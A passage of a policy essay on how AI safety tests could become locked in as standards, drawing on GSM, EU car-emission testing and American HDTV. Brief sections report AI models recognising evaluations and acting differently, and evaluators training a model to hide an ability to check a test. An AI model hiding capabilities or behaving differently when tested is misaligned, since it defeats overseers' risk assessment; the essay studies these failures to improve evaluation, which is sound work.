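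The EU car test is evidence that mutual recognition can weaken a test. It doesn't show that mutual recognition stops a country from adopting a better one, because the EU set the test for all its members. Countries can also make a test harder to replace by copying each other's rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that copying simplifies AI governance but "further ingrains existing rules".

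A presumption of conformity would protect a test less completely than reserved spectrum protected GSM. A developer could still use another test, but the official one would be the safest legal choice. The 2007 law on cars required them to meet emission limits "in normal use", but it did not define normal use or provide a test for it. National authorities approved cars with the NEDC alone, so passing that test came to count as meeting the law. The AI Act's demand for state-of-the-art evaluation could weaken in the same way once a harmonised standard names a specific test. The Commission had a legal duty to keep the car test realistic, but that did not prevent ten years of delay.

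The INSPIRE Directive of 2007, a European law on environmental data, is another example of a specification that aged badly. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive was written for fixed datasets and then clashed with live sensor networks. The Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air-quality systems. The paper still recommends agreeing on AI measurement standards early, before incompatible approaches become entrenched. It cites the telegraph convention of 1865, but the argument is weaker for safety tests because they don't have to connect to each other as telegraph lines do.

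Trained auditors and test equipment would be the installed base. Auditors who had learned one method, and companies that had built software for it, would have to pay to change. The car emissions case offers only limited support for this concern. Portable instruments needed years of development, but there is little sign that laboratories opposed the new tests to protect their equipment. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) focuses more on the potential conflicts of interest created by carmakers hiring the testers. An AI auditor whose customers are developers could have a similar reason to keep a test those developers like.

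Even honest officials have a reason to keep an old test, because its scores are hard to compare with those from a new one. If a new model scores 40% on a new test and its predecessor scored 30% on the old one, nobody can tell how much the danger has grown. With cars, changing the test could also affect taxes. Nineteen EU countries based car taxes on figures from the old test, the NEDC (Agence Europe's *ACEA calls for tax neutrality in new vehicle approval system*). A car that scored 100 grams on that test might score 120 on the new one, so its owner could pay more tax for a nearly identical car (Autovista24's *ACEA calls on governments to address the negative tax impact*).

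The EU had also promised carmakers in 2014 that their CO2 targets would be no harder to meet under the new test (Oeko-Institut, *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*), so it needed a way to convert scores between the two tests. The campaign group Transport & Environment argued that the conversion carried old loopholes into the new targets and weakened them by about 10 grams per kilometre (*'Test gaming will continue to undermine CO2 cuts after 2020'*). AI evaluators could avoid some of this by running the new test on older models, if they still have access to them.

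**Tuning to the test** has no real equivalent in GSM. Phone makers were supposed to build to the specification so that phones and networks would work together. But when an AI developer builds to a safety test, the score can improve while the danger stays the same. Engineers at some carmakers programmed software to reduce emission controls outside the temperature range used in laboratory tests, or after about as long as a test lasted. AI models can increasingly tell tests from real use, and one could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

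Tuning also gives the tested companies a reason to defend the test, since a new one would make their preparations worthless. Independent checks can limit the damage. In the United States, where testers had long checked cars already on the road, the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less than in Europe, according to ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017).

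**Weaker incentives** to develop better tests are the most speculative of the six. As in Cabral and Salant's model of shared standards, an evaluation company might see little point in developing a better test if every developer had to use the official one. But researchers built a better driving cycle, Artemis, while the NEDC was compulsory in Europe, and Europe did not adopt it.

### A switching problem with ten jurisdictions

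Mutual recognition could discourage governments from adopting a better test even if all of them wanted it. Suppose ten jurisdictions use the same test and accept each other's results. Recognition by each partner is worth 1, so each jurisdiction gets 9. A better test then appears, worth an extra 3 to any jurisdiction that uses it, but jurisdictions recognise each other's results only if they use the same test.

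The first jurisdiction to switch gains 3 and gives up 9. If k others have already switched, a jurisdiction gets 9 − k by keeping the old test and 3 + k by switching. Switching is therefore better when

3 + k > 9 − k, or k > 3

| Others that have switched | Keep the old test | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 |

Once four jurisdictions have switched, each of the others gains by following, and all ten end up with 12 each instead of 9. But the first four get only 6 each until others join, and a group would need at least eight members to be better off immediately. Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, governments can agree to switch together.

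The trap disappears if a jurisdiction can require both tests for an extra cost below 3. It then gets the 3 from the better test and keeps all 9 from recognition, so it gains by adding the new test without waiting for the others. Once all ten require both tests, each can drop the old one without losing a partner.

However, if requiring both tests is only a small burden, a single jurisdiction that never adopts the new test can keep the old one in use everywhere. Each of the other jurisdictions would lose 1 by dropping the old test, so they will keep requiring both if they lose less than 1 by doing so.

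The result also depends on officials recognising that the new test is better. If they value it at only 1, their jurisdiction will not switch until five others have, and will add the new test only if the extra cost is below 1.

### When two tests are as hard as two networks

Running two tests is usually much easier than building two mobile networks. Evaluators can run both tests on the same model, often on the same computers, whereas a second mobile network needs its own base stations, spectrum and phones. If AISI builds a harder version of its simulated company network, it can easily keep the old one for comparison.

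A weak test is harder to replace when testing depends on people who are hard to find. A study of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology needs volunteers, expert supervisors and strict secrecy, so doubling the number of studies could nearly double the cost. That would strain a unit as small as the European Commission's. Time can also be short, because every extra test before release delays a product.

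The new test also achieves little if developers can choose which test to pass. Most would choose the easier one, and the weak test would still determine which models reach the public. GSM had the same problem with phones that accepted both strong and weak ciphers. A government that uses both tests therefore has to require developers to pass both, or at least decide which result counts when the results differ.

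### Is AI testing more prone to lock-in than GSM?

A weak AI safety test may be harder to replace than a phone standard, partly because it can fail without anyone noticing. Callers notice a bad line and can complain or change operators, but when a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, the result looks the same as a correct pass until something goes wrong. The car test was easier to check than an AI test would be, because drivers paid for the extra fuel and could record how much they used. Nobody has a similar record of how often a model could have helped with an attack that never took place.

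The companies that take the test may also prefer a weak one. GSM operators wanted a better radio link because it let them serve more customers with the same spectrum. An AI developer, by contrast, may have to delay a release if it fails a test, so it will probably complain about a test that is too strict but has less reason to complain about one that is too lenient. Mistakes that make a test too lenient are therefore more likely to go uncorrected. AI models also improve much faster than cars or phones, so a test can become weak soon after governments adopt it.

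Other differences make lock-in less likely. Far fewer parties have to coordinate than with GSM, and ten governments already discuss testing methods together. No customer owns equipment that depends on an AI safety test, whereas many cars still depend on older mobile networks for emergency calls. A serious accident could also ruin a developer, which gives developers some reason to want accurate tests. Anthropic's voluntary limits on Claude Mythos Preview are one sign of that incentive.

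A long delay seems more likely than permanent lock-in. Governments can replace an AI test cheaply once they agree that it is weak, but they may be slow to find out, and the tested companies may dispute the evidence. For cars, new tests came about 12 years after the problems were known, and even a much shorter delay could be serious for AI.

### Could lenient tests crowd out strict ones?

AI companies could also settle on a weak test before any law requires it. In an early discussion of AI evaluations, one writer gave about a 10% chance to a scenario in which groups with different expertise propose rival safety standards, and AI companies choose a less demanding one from a consulting firm because the firm has experience in other industries. In this scenario, the companies could adopt the stricter standard as well, but they have just introduced one set of evaluations and have other priorities.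 Another participant asked whether lenient evaluators would attract more customers and start a race to the bottom.

Others in the field seemed confident this would not happen. They may have believed that the leading companies cared enough about catastrophic risks to want good tests, that evaluators had close relationships with those companies, and that few other groups would compete. Another objection was that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest, so a lenient standard need not hold the leaders back. One commenter worried instead that strict standards would slow the most responsible companies and let a careless rival get ahead.

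The expectation of little competition now looks doubtful. Government institutes, companies, universities and trade bodies all produce evaluations. Developers that can choose their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, as the European Parliament feared with carmakers. There is no direct evidence here that this has happened in AI. But the scenario exposes a weakness in the ten-jurisdiction example, which assumes that the main obstacles to adopting a second test are money and work. Managers and officials may not adopt even a cheap test if they believe they have already dealt with the problem.

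### Treating evaluations as standards

Calling an evaluation a standard can give it authority it has not earned. In the law journal essay *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI evaluations are replacing standards in policy without the agreement among experts and affected groups that normally gives a standard its authority. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation often comes first, and a company that sells the model may have designed the evaluation.

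A benchmark can seem neutral even though its designers decided whose safety matters and which harms to count. Companies can also present themselves as experts on child safety or elections because they have written tests on those subjects. Abdu and Jacobs cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared AI testing with the more mature testing of cars and aeroplanes in evidence to the US Senate. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation until the science improves. But Amodei was right that a rule which depends on testing needs tests that work, and the NEDC is an example of what can happen without them.

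The essay describes a field in which new benchmarks appear constantly and companies can choose the ones that suit them, which is almost the opposite of lock-in. But this could lead to lock-in if a regulator in a hurry gave legal force to a test that a developer had designed for its own purposes. The test would then be as permanent as a standard without having been scrutinized like one. The guidance from the network of ten governments has been discussed more than such a test would be, though mostly among officials and specialists.

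Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to involve the public and experts on each kind of harm in both steps. They do not expect a formal process alone to solve the problem, because standards bodies can also serve powerful companies.

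## How fast AI models outgrow their tests

GSM was developed slowly, but its air interface stayed in the lead long enough to make up for the delay. An AI test can go from nearly impossible for models to nearly useless in less time than GSM's engineers took to choose their radio method.

Standards bodies still work slowly. ISO usually takes about three years to bring a standard from proposal to publication, and its members then review it at least every five years. European standards follow a similar cycle. CEN and CENELEC adopted Europe's first harmonised AI standard a little over three years after the Commission asked for it.

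| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| GSM, from working group to choice of radio method | Almost 5 years |
| GSM, from that choice to the planned launch | About 4 years |
| GSM's air interface, from launch to the first European 3G networks | About 10 years |
| ISO or European standard, from proposal to publication | Usually about 3 years |
| ISO or European standard, from publication to review | Up to 5 years |
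| FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, from launch to a top score of 94% | 22 months |

### FrontierMath, from 2% to 94%

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. When the test came out in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it, Scientific American reported. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

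In August 2025 Todd had joined a panel of forecasters and predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Most of the other panelists expected slower progress. A standards committee relying on his forecast would have thought the test had about five years left, but it lasted only one more. Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, though forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

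Todd thinks he went wrong partly by underrating small gains at the bottom of the scale. If scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath's top score rose from 2% to 40% in about 13 months, which is a little over four doublings, or one every three months. At that rate, 2% becomes 100% in about 17 months. Real progress is less even, and it slows near the top because only the hardest problems remain. But models may still outgrow a test they all fail today in less than two years.

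Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%, so the 94% almost certainly comes from the corrected version. The progress was still real, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved half of the main problem set before the corrections.

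FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not danger. Once models solve nearly all of it, researchers can no longer use it to rank them, which is inconvenient but harmless. When models reach the same point on a safety test, researchers can no longer use it as evidence that the models are safe.

### When a test stops ruling out danger

A dangerous-capability test reassures developers most when the model fails it. If a model cannot plan how to obtain a virus, it probably cannot guide a beginner through the whole process. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because a real attack has steps that the test leaves out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, is more pessimistic. He said in evidence to the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling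 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

Leading models now score too well on many safety tests for the results to rule out dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang, the company warned that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible".

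Hacking tests reached the same point later in 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. When it released the model, OpenAI (2026) said that Astra had reached that level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for several tests side by side.

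| Test | Result | Mark that Anthropic had set |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Average score of experts, 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |
| Running an online influence campaign | In the range for the company's second tier of concern | Second tier |

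Anthropic classified the influence result as inconclusive, partly because the test "appears saturated". It assumed the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and kept its safeguards in place.

To assess the more serious danger, that a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. None has yet given any model a 4, so the scale can still register a stronger one, but the ratings depend on the rater. Two chemists put Mythos 5.1 on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic had already changed its safety policy in February 2026 to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier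 system card.

### Five ways a test wears out

Saturation is the easiest to measure, although the size of the problem depends on the method. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model tests. For each one they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap by SE, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance:

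R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too similar to tell apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 tests.

The finding that nearly half of all tests are saturated depends on a debatable choice about how to count questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 400 questions. With the usual formula, SE is about 1.9 percentage points, so the gap is clearly real and the index is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to keep a few huge tests from dominating their results. The 400 questions then count as 20, SE rises to 8.3 points and the index rises to about 0.7. When they tried the full number of questions, the order of the tests hardly changed, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category. Their ranking of the tests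 is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated ones.

The index is also high when all models do equally badly. If the top five had scored between 1% and 2% on 300 FrontierMath problems when the test launched, the index would have been about 0.94, even though the test was about to become very informative. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation.

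Of the tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Using newer tests in a standard is therefore little protection against saturation. Tests with more questions held up better, and those written by experts seemed to as well.

A nearly saturated test also gives imprecise results. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which a model fails half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The margin was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. An official applying a 24-hour limit could not have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it.

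Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model can then repeat memorized answers instead of solving the problems. FrontierMath allowed an unusually direct check, because OpenAI paid for the test and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in its main set, while Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, however, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so leakage probably does not explain much of the score.

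Leakage may matter more in hacking tests, which often use flaws already discussed online. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may have been harder, so the 61-point drop is an upper limit on the effect of leakage. Keeping questions secret does not fully solve the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturated about as often as public ones, though only four of the 60 tests they studied were private.

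Better tools can make a result out of date even if neither the test nor the model changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two runs of the same model on unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The better run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. The puzzles are harmless, but a gap that large in a hacking test could determine whether a model passes. If evaluators clear a model this year and someone writes better software for it next year, the result no longer describes what users can do with the model. Zhang notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so they could not correct the mistake in that case.

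People also find uses for a model that its tests didn't cover. This is hard to quantify, but an exercise in Anthropic's system card gives some idea of the effect. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to prove much, but a quiz that the model takes alone could not have measured how much it helps scientists outside their own field.

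Finally, a model that suspects it is being tested might behave unusually well, or might take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's researchers look inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test, and another model judges whether this affected their behaviour. It found an effect in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures from the company's system card and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up research priorities with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

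### Tests that were weak from the start

A test is valid if its score reflects the danger it is meant to measure. Validity has little to do with age. FrontierMath had wrong answers from the start, and Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 tests they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. Those 40 tests were older on average, so people had had more time to find their faults. Akhtar and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, often rejected working solutions.

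A test can be invalid even if models are far from saturating it. On the DNA test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten, so stronger models would still have plenty of room to improve. Anthropic still plans to drop the test because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. The influence test was doubtful both because of saturation and because the model had to persuade simulated people.

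High scores need the same caution. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions, yet the experts who worked with it found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. The virology questions measure knowledge, but an attacker would also need judgement.

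The same score can also mean different things for different attackers, because they need help with different steps. Zhang complains that developers routinely leave the attacker undefined, and proposes describing each one by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, two evaluators could imagine different attackers and draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

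### Does speed make lock-in less likely?

When rapid progress takes a model to 100% on a test, the problem is obvious, and evaluators have responded quickly. The security company Irregular already had a harder hacking test when Astra reached the top of ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath a month after announcing the errors. By contrast, the mobile industry took four years to ban the A5/2 cipher from phones after researchers published a serious attack on it.

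But these evaluators owned their tests and could change them without permission. A regulator would have to consult developers and perhaps amend a law. Replacements are also becoming more expensive. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform the models. Epoch AI's successor to FrontierMath uses 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. Each model is allowed up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, or about $20,000 for the full set. By late autumn, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026).

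Rapid progress in AI also weakens any rule that names a specific test. Suppose a test stays useful for L years after officials choose it, they take D years to write the rule, and they replace the test every R years. The test is then useful for only L − D of the R years it is in force.

| Case | L | D | R | Share of the time that the test is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived test, usual standards timetable | 2 | 3 | 5 | None |
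| Short-lived test, fast drafting | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 30% |
| Short-lived test, fast drafting and frequent revision | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 75% |
| Test that lasts as long as GSM's radio design | 15 | 3 | 5 | All of it |

The two-year life is a rough figure based on FrontierMath, and some safety tests may last longer. But on the usual timetable, a test would have to last eight years to stay useful until its first replacement. At first, drafting rules faster helps more than revising them often, because revisions achieve nothing if each new test is out of date before it takes effect.

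Whether anyone notices that a test has failed depends on how it failed. A saturated test errs by making models look too dangerous. If every new model passes a virology test, developers have to add safeguards to all of them, and they will soon ask for a better test. Outdated software, missing uses and models that underperform when they recognise a test all make a model look safer than it is, and such errors tend to go uncorrected. A model that remembers leaked answers looks more dangerous in a hacking test but safer in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

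The case for optimism is therefore strong for saturation but weak for most other kinds of test failure. It would be stronger if evaluators retested older models with current software and mostly got the same results. If retesting often showed that models were more dangerous than their original scores indicated, outdated tests would be a serious problem even where scores still looked informative.

It would also help to know how long regulators keep accepting a test after evaluators stop trusting it. A delay of a few months would suggest that the speed at which models outgrow tests protects against lock-in, while several years would suggest the opposite. China may provide the first example, because its 2024 standard already sets a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers for public chatbots. Researchers could check whether regulators there raise the mark or change the list of risks once nearly every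 chatbot passes.

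## Ways to set a standard without fixing a weak test

People who work on AI standards mostly agree that officials can leave some parts of a testing rule unchanged for years, but that other parts will need frequent changes. They disagree about who should write the changeable parts and whether to start before the science has settled.

### Who should write the tests

Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that formal bodies such as ISO should standardise only well-understood matters. They think ISO can set out how a company should manage risk, while faster specialist groups work out how to test the newest models. These groups include government institutes such as AISI and consortia such as MLCommons.

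Roberts and Ziosi compare AI standards with those for shipping containers. A factory can build and test a container from a standard that specifies its dimensions and strength, but if a standard only requires a company to evaluate its model, somebody still has to specify how. ISO is also slow, partly because its members have to reach consensus. It has a quicker procedure, in which an outside group submits a finished specification, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even this too slow for AI. They also warn that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard.

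The interviews were about fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as methods. One interviewee pointed out that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. Formal bodies may agree more easily on tests for hacking or weapons knowledge.

Leaving the tests to specialists also has drawbacks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a small group of like-minded governments high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a body open to all countries high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. If a consortium writes the test, its members may include the companies that have to pass it.

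Each leading developer has its own policy on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, but the definitions are vague and differ between companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies such as ISO or NIST agree on a list of the simpler abilities that come before each dangerous one, after the Frontier Model Forum has found a preliminary consensus among developers. Such a list would be closer to a shared vocabulary than to a test, so it could probably last longer than the tasks that measure each ability.

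### Starting before the science is ready

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues against waiting for mature risk management, which could take decades, because some evidence about dangerous AI may not exist until dangerous models do. He wants companies to develop safety policies as they develop products, by releasing a rough version, finding out what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks critics should focus less on how rigorous a policy is and more on how often the company revises it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

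He concedes that this is much harder for governments, because every change to a law starts a new political fight. He suggests three options. Lawmakers could require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. They could create expert institutes with few powers and expand them if the institutes earn trust. Or they could define what kinds of lawsuits people may bring over AI harms and let courts judge each case. California's and New York's transparency laws resemble the first option.

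A company that can revise its own policy can also loosen it. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to give less weight to yes-or-no thresholds. This could be a sensible response to tests that are no longer useful, or it could be a weakening of the company's commitment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Releasing a policy early works best when someone outside the company can see each revision and object to it.

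### Fixing the process but not the test

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, thinks a good process for identifying and evaluating risks can outlast many generations of AI, but particular tests will need updating as models improve. He said this on a February 2026 panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026).

Process standards age slowly partly because they require few specifics. A company can identify a risk, run a test and record the result, as the standard requires, even if the test could never have found the danger. A member of the panel's audience worried that industry would write standards it could easily satisfy, and that governments lacked the skill to check. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind replied that regulators would not accept very abstract standards as evidence that a company had obeyed the law. That is reassuring only if regulators have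 enough experts to judge, and the European Commission has few.

A process standard can reduce this risk by requiring developers to show that their test works. Medical laboratories check a test on samples that they know contain the disease. Similarly, an evaluator could run a new hacking test on a model that has already completed AISI's 32-step attack. If that model scores badly, the test is failing to measure an ability the model has. Evaluators could also train a model to hide an ability and see whether the test still detects it.

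### Test libraries and expiry dates

A law can refer to a library of approved tests instead of naming a single test. A designated body would add and remove tests without new legislation, much as 3GPP changed mobile standards through successive releases.

Whoever runs the library decides in practice what counts as adequate testing. Developers have the most expertise, but also a reason to keep lenient tests. A government institute is more independent, though it may rely on developers for access to their models. Funders can also gain access to test material, as OpenAI did when it paid for FrontierMath and received most of its solutions. Governments could charge developers a fee for the library but give them no vote on its contents and no access to some of the tasks. They could also require the library's managers to publish their reasons for adding or removing any test.

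A test can be replaced without rebuilding everything around it. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm told the February panel that safety tests need different prompts for different languages but can run on the same software. An evaluation library could likewise change its tasks and keep its software.

An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a test, but its effect depends on what happens when the test expires. If the duty to test lapses as well, developers gain by delaying a replacement. If officials can renew the old test with a signature, they may do so every time. A better rule would keep the duty to evaluate but stop treating a good result on the expired test as evidence of safety. Developers would then want a replacement too. A worrying result on the old test should still count, since the test's age does not make the model safer.

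An expiry date is also not enough on its own. A two-year expiry date would have come too late for FrontierMath. The rule could end a test's approval earlier if its tasks leak or if leading models reach a score that officials set in advance.

### Letting developers choose among several tests

Approving several tests lets evaluators compare them and avoid relying on a single test with its blind spots. But developers may choose the easiest test, just as carmakers could choose the most lenient approval authority. Roberts and Ziosi warn of the same problem with the organisations that write AI standards, and call it forum shopping.

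The danger remains even if all the tests are equally strict. Suppose each of three tests wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model gets held back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes one test, chosen at random by the regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Developer takes all three and reports the best result | 49% | 0.1% |
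| Developer must pass all three | 0.8% | 27% |

Letting developers try all three tests and report only the best result more than doubles the chance that a dangerous model gets through. Requiring models to pass all three almost removes that chance, but it holds back many safe models and costs more. In practice, the tests would share some weaknesses, so passing all three would give less protection than the table suggests. If developers have to report every attempt, regulators can keep the benefits of having different tests without letting developers hide bad results.

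### "State of the art" in court

Lawmakers can avoid naming a test by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art, as the AI Act does. The requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without new legislation. But a court may have to decide years later what the state of the art was when the developer ran its tests, and each side can find experts to support its view. That uncertainty could make a regulator reluctant to impose a fine. It also leads careful companies to ask for a list of acceptable tests. If the law then protects anyone who uses a listed test, the problem of an outdated official test returns.

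Regulators can make a "state of the art" requirement easier to enforce by collecting evidence of the tests developers already use. If a company's own researchers use a harder test internally, the company can hardly call an easier one state of the art. A standard can also name a test as the minimum and require developers to go further when they know of a better method.

### Competition before selection: American HDTV

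A government can also let rival designs compete before choosing one. The United States did this for high-definition television (HDTV). Its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set up an advisory committee in 1987 and received 23 proposals, all of them analogue. The committee decided to test only systems that had been built, and mergers and withdrawals soon left a handful.

In June 1990, on the last day for entries, General Instrument submitted an all-digital high-definition television system. This surprised almost everyone in the industry, according to Farrell and Shapiro's *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (1992), because many experts had expected such a system to take another decade. Within a year, all the other remaining competitors except the Japanese broadcaster NHK had developed digital systems too.

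| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The FCC sets up its advisory committee |
| June 1990 | General Instrument enters the first all-digital system |
| Mid-1991 to end of 1992 | Three laboratories test the competing systems |
| February 1993 | The committee finds the four digital systems better than the analogue one, but wants improvements to all four |
| May 1993 | The digital competitors agree to combine their designs |
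| March to August 1995 | The laboratories test the combined system |
| December 1996 | The FCC adopts the main elements of the standard |
| June 2009 | The last full-power stations end analogue broadcasts |

The last two dates come from ATSC (2009), the organisation that wrote the detailed standard. According to *Digital television and HDTV in America* (Flaherty, 1994), the FCC had planned to choose a standard in the second quarter of 1993, so it finished about three and a half years late.

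The FCC Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service's *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995) attributes at least two years of delay to the arrival of digital technology, an advance it calls "well worth the wait". After laboratory and field tests, the committee's technical experts concluded that the combined system was better than any of the four original digital ones. Testing cost far less than development. The main test centre received more than $15 million from its sponsors and $7.5 million in fees from the competitors, while Japanese companies and their government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion on HDTV.

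Japan and Europe had each chosen an analogue television system early and supported it with public money, but by 1995 both were working on digital replacements. Europe had chosen its system just before the technology changed. It had also committed early to GSM and done well, but by then the Paris trials had already shown that digital radio was better than analogue.

Farrell and Shapiro give competition only part of the credit, because the United States also benefited from choosing later. But they think an early central choice would certainly have passed over General Instrument, which few people had taken seriously.

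The contest also had flaws that could recur in AI testing. Local television stations expected HDTV to be expensive and bring in little extra revenue, so they benefited from delay. The FCC's promise of a standard also discouraged cable and satellite companies from launching their own systems. AI developers could similarly benefit from a trial period that never ends. Farrell and Shapiro also feared that the committee would choose an expensive system, because its laboratories could measure picture quality but not future manufacturing costs. An AI trial could similarly favour tests that are easy to grade by computer over tests that measure the danger well.

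The competition also closed to newcomers eventually. In 1994 and 1995 an industry group proposed a different transmission method, COFDM, a relative of the technique later used for 4G. The committee's experts decided that the COFDM equipment was not ready for testing and that supporters had not shown the method to be better in most markets. Engineers elsewhere continued to develop it for use in Europe and Asia. Any trial has to close at some point, so a standard needs a way to adopt better methods afterwards.

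For AI, a trial could run several candidate tests on the same models for a year, with no legal consequences for the developers. Evaluators can't see which safety test is right as directly as television engineers, who could show the pictures to ordinary viewers, so they would need models with known abilities or results from slower studies with human experts. Officials should also decide beforehand how the trial will end, because a provisional choice can become the final one, as the "working assumption" at Madeira did within months when it became Europe's choice.

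### Keeping scores comparable when the test changes

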